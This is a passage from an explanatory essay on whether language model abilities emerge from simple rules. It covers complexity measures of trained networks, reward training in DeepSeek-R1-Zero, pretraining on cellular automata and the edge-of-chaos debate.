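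The proof also fits poorly with the view that a language model is a collection of separate calculators. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes how the proof combines tools from several areas, including automorphic forms and Galois representations, and then uses analysis to reach the conclusion. Combining distant areas of mathematics is close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by analogy. But some of the guiding analogies came from Alpöge, so the proof is weaker evidence about what Claude could do alone.

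The 17-million-line proof is a weaker example of doing more with more than it first appears. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted much of the length was probably unnecessary and that making it so long was partly a joke. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines five days after the release. This version is less than a two-hundredth of the length, proves the same theorems and also passed all the checks.

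Even the short version is far from a few ideas that one person could explain to another. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory with the help of several AI models. The draft of November 22 is 265 pages long. Although the Lean proof is complete, the draft's account of the central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove.

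Mathematicians had the same complaint about earlier results. When Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials, in July, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago told Fortune (2026) that such results give the "how" without the "why". Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, compared them to a tablet that Moses brings down the mountain and that reads "Cancer can be cured". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that something should count as a proof only if it gives people insight.

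These complaints are reasonable, but they are mostly about what people have learned from the proofs. Krakauer and colleagues are asking whether the model itself works with a few powerful ideas. Only evidence from inside the model could settle that. The length of either version can't, because a model could find a short proof by trying an enormous number of things, or write out a few good ideas at great length.

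Krakauer and colleagues also require intelligence to work across a broad range of problems, and a mathematical proof is not much evidence of such breadth. Williams suggests that the ability to produce one may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Other sceptics have moved on to the ability to ask good questions. *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) describes a fellow researcher who, less than a week after the proof, said that AI is incapable of genuine creativity and that this is why no AI has come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström considers this a frantic moving of the goalposts. The inference is also poor, because in October 2026 one could have said the same about proving the hypothesis. If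 the researcher's reason is that models only predict words, the comparison with evolution answers it. But that comparison gives no reason to think that a model can ask such a question, and the only way to find out is to see whether one does.

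## Where a trained network's complexity comes from

The main weakness in the comparison between automata and language models is that a language model takes much of its complexity from human writing, while an automaton generates its own. A language model can answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany because people wrote this in the text it was trained on. In the Game of Life, the rule and five live cells are enough to produce a glider, with no further input.

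### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in emergence

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence by where the structure comes from. In *knowledge-out* emergence, large numbers of identical or nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce something complex. One of their examples is quartz, a crystal that forms when enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed the atoms for this and no process selected them for it.

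In *knowledge-in* emergence, a system extracts facts, rules and other structured information from surroundings that are already complex. Organisms, brains, economies and language models all do this. Adaptation also changes the parts individually, so each weight in a trained network has its own value, whereas one water molecule is much like another. Krakauer and colleagues observe that in these cases people often replace "emergence" with words such as "evolved", "trained" or "learned".

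The Game of Life is in the same category as crystals. Biological development is harder to classify. Krakauer and colleagues list Turing patterns as knowledge-in because evolution produced the activators and inhibitors in an animal's skin. But Turing's equations apply equally well to chemicals that never evolved.

A knowledge-in system can still be emergent in their sense if it forms a compact large-scale description inside itself. But they suspect that "programmed" is often the better word for a language model, and they suggest three ways text could program one. Text might be a fairly complete, compressed description of the world. It might mirror an inner language in which people think. Or it might work like a programming language, with training getting the network to carry out the instructions. They have no conclusive evidence for any of these. But the more information about the world the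 text contains, the less remarkable the abilities of a model trained on it are.

### The shortest recipe for a network

Kolmogorov complexity makes the contrast more exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $U$ is a fixed universal computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. Changing to another programming language changes $K$ by no more than a constant, which is the same for every $x$.

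Running Rule 30 for a million steps from one black cell produces a triangle of about a trillion cells, which takes about a trillion bits to list cell by cell. A program that draws the triangle needs only the rule's table (8 bits), the starting cell, the number of steps (20 bits) and a short piece of code for applying the table, so the pattern's complexity is tiny. By contrast, there is almost certainly no program for a trillion coin tosses that is much shorter than the list of results, since fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be shortened by even 10 bits.

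Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the rule that matters for training. Processing an object with a fixed procedure cannot raise its Kolmogorov complexity by more than about the length of the procedure. Training is such a procedure if the run is exactly repeatable. It turns text and a random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, into weights. So

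$$K(\text{weights}) \le K(\text{code}) + K(\text{text}) + K(\text{seed}) + \text{a constant}.$$

DeepSeek-V3-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, shows how unequal these terms are. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The other assumptions below are rough.

| | Assumption | Length in bits |
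|---|---|---|
| Random seed | One 64-bit number | 64 |
| Training code | One megabyte | 8 million |
| Weights, written out | 16 bits each | 11 trillion |
| Text, compressed | An average loss of 2, or 2.9 bits per token | 43 trillion |
| Text, uncompressed | 17 bits per token | 250 trillion |

Even after compression, the text is about five million times as long as the code. It is also longer than the list of weights, so the best upper limit on the trained weights' complexity is their own size, 11 trillion bits. Before training, the weights look random, but a program can regenerate all 671 billion from the code and the seed, so their complexity is at most about 8 million bits. Any complexity the trained weights have beyond that must come from the text. If the training text had been the letter "a" repeated trillions of times, the finished network would have just as many weights, but its recipe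 would still be about a megabyte.

These are upper limits, and nobody can prove that the weights are complex. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that any formal system of proof has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular object's complexity is above it. The evidence for complexity is indirect, because it comes from what the model can do. A model that can state many unrelated facts, such as people's birthdays, has to store them somehow.

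### AlphaZero and logical depth

A network can have a rich ability without having been trained on rich data, as AlphaZero shows. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human without studying any human games. It began with random weights and the rules, and played against itself. For any position, its network estimates who will win and which moves are promising, and a search uses those estimates to explore what could happen next and choose a move. Training then brings the network's estimates closer to the search's choices and to the result of the game. Better estimates make the search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

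Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to pose a puzzle about information. The rules of chess and the learning method are short, and together with a seed they determine the weights. By Kolmogorov's measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet its weights take up megabytes, and people have extracted openings, tactics and long-term strategy from its play.

AlphaZero also gives the simple-rules argument an example with both a short recipe and a rich ability, which cellular automata and embryos do not. But its recipe included a goal, which the Game of Life lacks, and its ability was limited to a few board games.

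The example applies to only some of what a language model can do. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, so a program can find good moves by computing. But a model has to learn from data which city is the capital of Germany, because no short rule that anyone could run would produce that fact. Mathematics is more like chess. A short program could go through every possible text in order of length, check each one with Lean, and stop at the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 shows that a proof exists, so the program would eventually stop, and the proof it found would have low Kolmogorov complexity. However, the search would take vastly longer than the age of the universe.

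Kolmogorov complexity ignores how much computation a program needs to run. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that counts it. An object's *logical depth* is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to produce it. A page of zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A page of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program more or less contains the whole list and only has to print it. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, since producing them took thousands of hours on specialised chips and nobody knows a much faster way.

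However, depth measures only how much computation something takes to produce, and that computation can be useless. As far as anyone knows, finding the first million cells of Rule 30's centre column takes hundreds of billions of cell updates. If there is no short cut, the column is deep for its length, but it still isn't the answer to any question.

### What a limited observer can learn

A player with unlimited computing power could work out perfect chess from the rules, so it wouldn't need to learn strategy. Players with limited computing power have to learn strategy even though the rules imply it. Finzi and colleagues base *epiplexity*, their measure of learnable structure, on this difference.

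Take some data $X$ and consider every program $P$ that assigns probabilities to possible data and runs within a time limit $T$. The best program, $P^*$, is the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits still needed to record the data once the program has made its predictions. A longer program lowers the total only if it saves more bits than it adds. The epiplexity of the data is the length of $P^*$, and the second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that remains unpredictable.

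Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives each side a probability of one half. An endless alternation of 0 and 1 also has almost none, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program and a seed produce it. But it looks like coin tosses to an observer with limited time and no seed, so it also has almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing for that observer to learn.

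Finzi and colleagues apply the same idea to the Game of Life. With enough time, an observer can predict a grid by applying Conway's rule at every step, which takes a very short program. An observer without that time does better by learning what gliders and other objects look like, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. This takes a longer program, so an observer with limited computing power has reason to learn more structure than the rule contains. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that Life meets their formal definition of emergence, but they found similar behaviour when they trained networks to predict an elementary automaton.

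In practice, they estimate epiplexity by training a network and adding up how far its loss on each new token is above its final loss. If the loss averages one bit above its final value for a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. The loss never falls on random data and falls at once on very simple data, so both give small totals. They also use a slower, more rigorous method, which usually ranks datasets in the same order. Text had the highest epiplexity of the data they compared, above chess games and well above images, where more than 99% of the information was unpredictable pixel detail. Human writing therefore seems unusually rich in structure that a network can learn, which fits the knowledge-in account.

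But predicting data can also require a method that played no part in producing them. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards. A reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues.

They tested a simple version of this. A program randomly generated a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, then used the table to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. A language model received the table with some parts missing, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it had to use the given parts and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The trained models reached the loss expected from doing both, although the program that made the data never estimated anything.

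Even the order of the data can affect how much structure a network learns. When records of chess games gave the final position before the moves, they were harder for networks to predict than records in the usual order, but the networks learned more structure and were later better at judging which side had the advantage. Both versions contain the same games, so their Kolmogorov complexity is practically the same.

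The text supplies most of the information in a trained network, but training is also a very large computation, and it can build methods that the writers never used. "Programmed by data" is therefore too simple if it means that a network can only contain methods that were already in its data. Epiplexity measures how much structure a network acquires, but it doesn't measure whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

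### Reflection learned from reward

The clearest claim that a language model acquired complex reasoning from a simple rule concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by training DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning. In earlier practice, developers often showed a model worked solutions first. *DeepSeek-R1* describes skipping that stage and using this procedure:

1. Give the model a problem in mathematics, programming or logic, and ask it to write out its reasoning before its answer.
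2. Sample 16 responses.
3. Reward each response for a correct answer and for using the required format, whatever the reasoning says.
4. Make the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely.

If $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, the size and direction of the change depend on its *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

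where the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 responses. Suppose that all 16 use the right format and four have the right answer. Counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. DeepSeek's researchers stressed that they had not taught the model how to solve problems. They wrote that "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

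The rewards contained very little information compared with the model. Training used 512 responses per step, about 5.3 million in all. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per response. The correctness rewards supplied at most about 5.3 million bits, under a megabyte, and the format rewards at most as much again. DeepSeek's starting weights take up about 11 trillion bits.

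Morris and colleagues also showed how small a useful change can be. They took a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion parameters, which had already learned to follow instructions, and let reinforcement learning adjust only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total. These numbers controlled a change to the model's weights along directions fixed in advance. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. It is hard to see how 26 bytes could contain a method for solving word problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights. (Qwen models may also have met similar problems in pre-training.)

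The amount of information in the rewards doesn't settle where DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning came from, though. AlphaZero also gets only a win, a draw or a loss from a game of chess, and it didn't know how to play beforehand. What the base model had learned before the rewards began is better evidence. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore a lot of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to the paper, this enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve the good ones. "From incentives alone" therefore describes the last stage of training accurately but is misleading about where the reasoning came from.

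### What the base models could already do

Several studies have found checking and backtracking in base models before any reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* and test how much reinforcement learning changes a model. Their base model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on an average attempt, and 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions, but it raised accuracy to 18.4%, nine-tenths of the gain from reinforcement learning.

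Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, produced about a third of the gain. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the rest. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution but needed help at a few points, and the trained model's ability to choose what to write at those points was a real improvement.

Another test gives the base model many attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

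$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models by their chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts. Reward-trained models did better on the first attempt, but base models matched or overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They found that learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

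Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from and reached a similar conclusion. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model could sometimes solve. Problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the reward-trained models had solved, and 3.5% of these successes held up. But the starting models, several of which were used for more than one released model, had already learned to reason at length, so reward training may have had less to add.

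Newer evidence from another task points the other way. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that writes formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. On a test of 300 problems, with up to 256 attempts at each, the reward-trained model solved 33 that its starting model did not, and the starting model solved one that the trained model did not. The trained model solved more problems with 8 attempts than the starting model did with 256.

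Whether those 33 solutions were already in the starting model depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained one would eventually write a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A useful question is whether the starting model would find a solution in a realistic number of attempts.

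This also explains how researchers can describe similar results so differently. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves a 20-step problem about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 98%, it solves the problem two times in three. One researcher could say that training only made existing steps more reliable, and another that the model can now solve a problem that was out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that reward training creates new abilities by improving the smaller steps they depend on.

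### When reward training can add something

If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong and earn the same reward, the formula gives each an advantage of zero, because each is exactly average. The problem then has no effect on the model, even if the model could have learned a lot from it.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this limit. They found problems that a model could barely solve, or could not solve at all, in 256 attempts, and trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them before using reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. The worked solutions made the difference by adding a little outside information,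 so this is a small case of knowledge-in.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) examined whether reward training can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. In that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. All three models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem.

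Reinforcement learning didn't help two of the models, but the third learned to solve nearly half the problems. Qu later found that this model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reward. When Qu showed the models 100 examples of mixed operations before reinforcement learning, all three started to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then improved them greatly.

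Results from other experiments differ on how much help a model needs. Qu describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions separately, then learned by reinforcement to apply one after the other, and used this skill in new settings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve longer ones, but models that knew only the separate parts did not improve. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that models seldom combined mathematical skills they had practised separately. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had more success with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to solve larger puzzles than those in training and to use forms of solution that had not appeared in training.

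Most of these experiments used small models, and outsiders cannot repeat them on the unreleased base models behind the leading chatbots. But the method itself requires an occasional success, which is why AlphaZero could begin with random weights and DeepSeek-R1-Zero could not. Even random games of chess sometimes end in checkmate, and in self-play the opponent is always equally weak, so AlphaZero had wins and losses to learn from at the start. A language model with random weights would answer a competition problem with meaningless strings of tokens. Practically all of them would be wrong and in the wrong format, so nearly every advantage would be zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn from incentives because its base model, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, was already right 15.6% of the time.

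## Language models trained on cellular automata

Researchers have trained language models on patterns generated by cellular automata, combining two systems that the simple-rules argument only compares. A short program can generate any number of these patterns, and none of them contains human writing. If training on them helps a model with text or chess, some of what networks usually learn from human writing could come from another source.

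### One network for each rule

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2025), Zhang, Patel and colleagues trained separate copies of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on different elementary rules. For each rule, they started from random rows, ran the rule for 1,000 steps and cut out windows 100 cells wide and 60 steps long. Each copy had to predict the next row from the rows before it.

The researchers then froze the network's internal weights and trained only new input and output layers for each test. In an easy reasoning test, squares changed colour in a fixed order and the network had to continue the sequence. In a harder one, shapes also turned and moved. In a third test, the network had to predict the next move in chess games between strong players. The weights were frozen because the network could otherwise have learned the tasks from scratch, regardless of what it had learned from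 the automaton.

Most of the networks eventually mastered the reasoning tests, so the researchers compared how quickly they reached 80% accuracy. For chess, they compared final accuracy. They measured the complexity of each rule's patterns mainly by counting the different stretches of cells they contained (Lempel–Ziv complexity). This measure's correlation with performance was 0.73 on the easy reasoning test, 0.39 on the hard one and 0.44 on chess (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Networks trained on uniform and periodic rules did worse on average than those trained on chaotic and complex ones, and the complex rules (class 4) were best for chess. But networks trained on some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on the harder tests. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" between order and chaos, and conjectured that creating intelligence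 "may require only exposure to complexity".

As a control, some networks were trained on patterns whose rows had been shuffled in time, with each row left intact. These networks learned the easy test much more slowly, and two never reached 80%. The benefit therefore depended on how one row led to the next.

The conjecture goes far beyond these results. Chess accuracy ranged only from about 18% to 20.5% across rules. The correlations also depend on how one measures complexity. One alternative, the Lyapunov exponent, describes how fast a small change in the starting row spreads. It had no significant correlation with performance on the hard reasoning test (0.08) or on chess (0.28).

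The researchers suggest that models trained on some chaotic rules did badly because the patterns are too random to predict. This explanation is doubtful for Rule 150, under which a cell becomes black if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are black. As under every elementary rule, each row exactly determines the next. But in a random row, knowing two of the three cells does not help predict the outcome, so a network that has learned part of the rule predicts no better than one that has learned nothing. Rule 150 may instead be hard to learn. Rule 105 is the same rule with the outcomes reversed.

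It is also unclear what the successful networks learned. Those trained on more complex patterns paid more attention to the previous ten rows, although they needed only the present row. Zhang and colleagues think this use of history helped with other tasks, but attention to earlier rows doesn't show what a network does with them. Finzi and colleagues describe a pressure to learn about gliders and other large structures, which may also have helped. But that pressure should be strongest for predictions many steps ahead, and networks trained to predict one step ahead generally did better on the tests than those trained to predict five.

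### Automata before text

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model first on automata and then on ordinary text, which is closer to the way developers build language models. They hypothesized that text is good training material mainly because of its structure, rather than its meaning.

Like the automaton that grew a lizard, the researchers' automaton used small neural networks as rules, but with random weights. Each run took place on a 12 × 12 grid of cells with ten possible states. The researchers kept only runs that the compression program gzip could not shrink to half their size. They turned each 2 × 2 block of cells into a token, which gives $10^4 = 10{,}000$ possible tokens, and trained the language model to predict the next one. Every run had a new rule, so the model could not rely on memorising one and had to work out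 each rule from the grids it had already seen.

After 164 million tokens of this, they replaced the model's input and output layers and trained the whole model on text. They measured the result by *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 14 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. These are the final figures for models with 1.6 billion parameters, with the same number of tokens in each kind of first stage:

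| First stage of training | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Sequences of balanced brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| General web text (C4) | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| Educational web text (FineWeb-Edu) | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

Starting with automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, while starting with text made little or no difference. A model that started with automata ended with 5% lower perplexity than one that started with about ten times as many tokens of educational text (1.6 billion), and it learned 1.4 times as fast. In the largest experiment, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 98 billion tokens of text, starting with automata lowered perplexity by about 6% and made training up to 1.6 times as fast.

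The models in the web-text column all went on to train on 9 billion tokens of text, so the first 164 million tokens added less than 2% more of the same material, whereas automata added something different. The comparison therefore doesn't show that automata are better training material than text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text learns mostly shallow, local patterns at first, while each automaton run gives it a new rule to infer. When they tested a model on text while it was still training on automata alone, its predictions improved slightly at first, but the improvement did not last.

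The gains on reasoning tests were modest. The model solved 37.9% of school-level word problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 36.6%. On BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of tasks, its score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts per question but fell slightly with one. On HumanEval, a programming test, it did not significantly outperform a model trained only on code.

The benefit of first training on automata depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on their size and spread. To test this, the researchers gave a smaller model random weights with the same basic statistics as those of a model trained on automata. Its perplexity was 17.77, hardly better than the 17.83 of an ordinary model, while a model actually trained on automata reached 16.32.

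### Which layers and which patterns helped

To find out which parts of the model carried the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset different parts before training it on text. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most. For web text, resetting the layers of neurons worked better than keeping them, while for code it made almost no difference.

They also looked for induction heads, parts of an attention layer that help to continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appears early in a text and "A" appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier "B". The researchers set a threshold that only 1% of the heads in untrained models passed. In models trained on automata, roughly a fifth of the heads passed it, 22 times as many. Induction heads are a plausible way for training on automata to help with text, but a comparison with untrained models can't show that automata produce them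 better than text does.

The most useful level of complexity depended on the text used in later training. For web text, the best automata were those whose output gzip could not compress below 50% of its original size. For code, the best compressed to between 30% and 40%. Web text itself is also less compressible than code, compressing to between 60% and 70% compared with about 32%. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest matching the automata to the text, which is reasonable but rests on only two kinds of text. Greater complexity was not always an advantage. Automata with two states per cell produce simpler patterns than those with ten or fifteen, but their benefit kept growing with more data after the benefit of the others had levelled off.

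Other simple programs can also generate useful training data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the output of various short programs and then on specific tasks. Training on Rule 110 raised accuracy from 76% to 91% at adding numbers written in reverse, so that digits are carried in the direction of writing. But it lowered accuracy at sorting from 83% to 77% and did not help a network find an item in a long list. Training on balanced brackets raised accuracy at finding the item from about 10% to 98%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the most helpful sequences.

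For their larger experiments on text, Jiang and colleagues left out Rule 110 and used three operations on lists (sorting, removing duplicates and merging two lists). A model trained first on only 2.1 million tokens of this data needed 55% as much web text to reach the same loss. Their findings about layers differ from those of Lee and colleagues. More of the benefit came from the layers of neurons for ordinary language and from attention for code. The two teams used different data and models, so it is too early to say that attention is generally the part that matters.

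### Learning a rule from examples

*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) tests how well a network can learn the automaton itself. It uses rows of 20 cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of the two neighbours on each side. These five cells have 32 possible colourings, so there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. The network was given ten successive rows and had to predict a later one. None of the test rules had appeared in training, so it had to infer each rule from the rows.

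The model predicted 96% of the cells in the next row correctly, but 80% in the row after that and fewer than 75% further ahead. Guessing would give about 50%. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, counted a prediction as correct only if the whole row was right. It reports 95% accuracy for the next row, 40% for the second and less than 25% for the third and fourth.

Predicting further ahead is harder because each cell depends on more of the present row. One step ahead, it depends on 5 cells, two steps ahead on 9, and four steps ahead on 17. A table that gave the outcome four steps ahead directly would need $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ entries instead of 32. A network could instead apply the 32-entry table four times, but it has a fixed number of layers in which to do so. Some rules, but not most, have a convenient shortcut. Under Rule 90, for example, a cell will be black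 in two steps exactly when the cells two places to its left and right now differ.

Burtsev found good evidence that the number of layers limits how far ahead a network can predict. A network trained to predict four rows at once needed 2 layers to get the first right, 4 for the second, 7 for the third and 10 for the fourth. Finding the rule was not the main difficulty, because a network given the rule in advance made nearly perfect predictions for the first two steps but still got only about 75% of the cells right further ahead. In *Beyond Memorization*, extra layers also helped much more than wider ones, although predictions four steps ahead remained poor even with 16 layers.

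Writing out the intermediate rows largely solved the problem. Each new row becomes part of the input, so the network can use all its layers again for the next step. Networks trained to do this correctly predicted more than 90% of rows up to four steps ahead. Once a network could predict one step ahead, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final row also taught it to predict three steps ahead.

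The same paper tested chatbots on an equivalent game, in which seven friends around a table raise or lower their hands according to a hidden rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that reasons at length before answering, predicted 72% of rounds correctly one step ahead and 69% four steps ahead. The other models did worse, and none reached 10% on a harder version with twenty friends. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show what chatbots can do now.

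### The edge of chaos

The phrase "edge of chaos" in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper comes from an older dispute about automata. In 1990, Christopher Langton described rules by a number called lambda (λ), which for black and white cells is the share of entries in the rule's table that give black. Rule 110 has five such entries out of eight, so its λ is 0.625. Langton found that as λ rose from zero to one half, typical behaviour went from static to repeating, then complex, then chaotic. Computation requires a system to both store and transmit information, and Langton expected rules that could do both to be most common near the boundary between order and chaos.

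Norman Packard had tested a similar idea in 1988 by evolving rules for a task. The automaton had to turn every cell to 1 if a row began with more 1s than 0s, and to 0 if it began with more 0s. Each cell responded to seven cells, including itself, so a rule's table had 128 entries. A program scored a population of random tables, discarded the worst, and combined and mutated the others to replace them. After 100 generations, the rules had gathered near λ values of 0.24 and 0.83, close to where Packard placed the two boundaries with chaos. (There are two because exchanging black and white turns a low λ into a high one.)

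Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, repeated Packard's experiment and got a different result. After 30 runs, the rules had gathered around 0.43 and 0.57, with none near Packard's boundaries. Melanie Mitchell later co-wrote the paper on knowledge-in and knowledge-out emergence.

Values near one half are to be expected because the task treats 0s and 1s alike. A table with mostly 0s will remove 1s from some rows in which they are the majority, and may then give the wrong answer. An existing rule that people had designed for another purpose has a λ of exactly one half and scored 0.98, while the best evolved rules scored about 0.95. Mitchell and colleagues could not explain Packard's result, partly because they could not obtain all the details of his experiment. They showed that the experiment was not good evidence that computation is favoured at the edge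 of chaos, though they did not refute the general idea. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite the Mitchell paper as finding that rules near the edge are more capable of complex tasks.

The newer experiments avoid part of the criticism. Zhang and colleagues measured the patterns a rule produces, which is more informative than λ. For instance, λ can't distinguish rules 30 and 90, because it is one half for both. The argument about 0s and 1s doesn't apply either, because the network performs the task, not the automaton. But for the same reason, Langton's idea doesn't support the new results. Langton asked which automata can compute, and a rule could produce good training data without being able to compute anything useful.

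The criticism that the best rules depend on the task still applies. Code and web text benefited from different automata, and Rule 110 helped with one kind of arithmetic but made sorting worse. The results of Lee and colleagues also give little support to the idea that automata between order and chaos work best, since the best automata for web text were in the most complex group they tested. Their experiments do support the broader claim that training on automata can help.

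That claim is about training data. The networks were still transformers that learned by gradient descent, and nothing in the experiments required them to work like automata inside. Sorted lists also make good training data, so being useful for training doesn't show that a language model resembles the data. The experiments weaken the view that everything useful in a language model comes from human writing, because a few lines of code can generate patterns from which a network can learn to look for rules. But researchers had to train and test the networks to find out which patterns helped.

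## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers make them larger, but some of their abilities have seemed to appear suddenly. These jumps can be compared to water freezing. If the comparison holds, a new ability is what simple parts produce once there are enough of them, which would support using the simple-rules argument to make predictions. Researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real, and the comparison could fail even if they are.

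### Smooth loss and sudden addition

The steady improvement follows a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computation spent on training it. In a simple version, a model with $N$ parameters has an average loss of

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where researchers estimate the constants $c$ and $a$ from models they have already trained. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. Similar formulas have held over a more than ten-million-fold range, so developers can forecast a large model's loss fairly well before they train it.

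Individual abilities have been harder to forecast. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) highlights GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, which jumped from under 1% in versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters to 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

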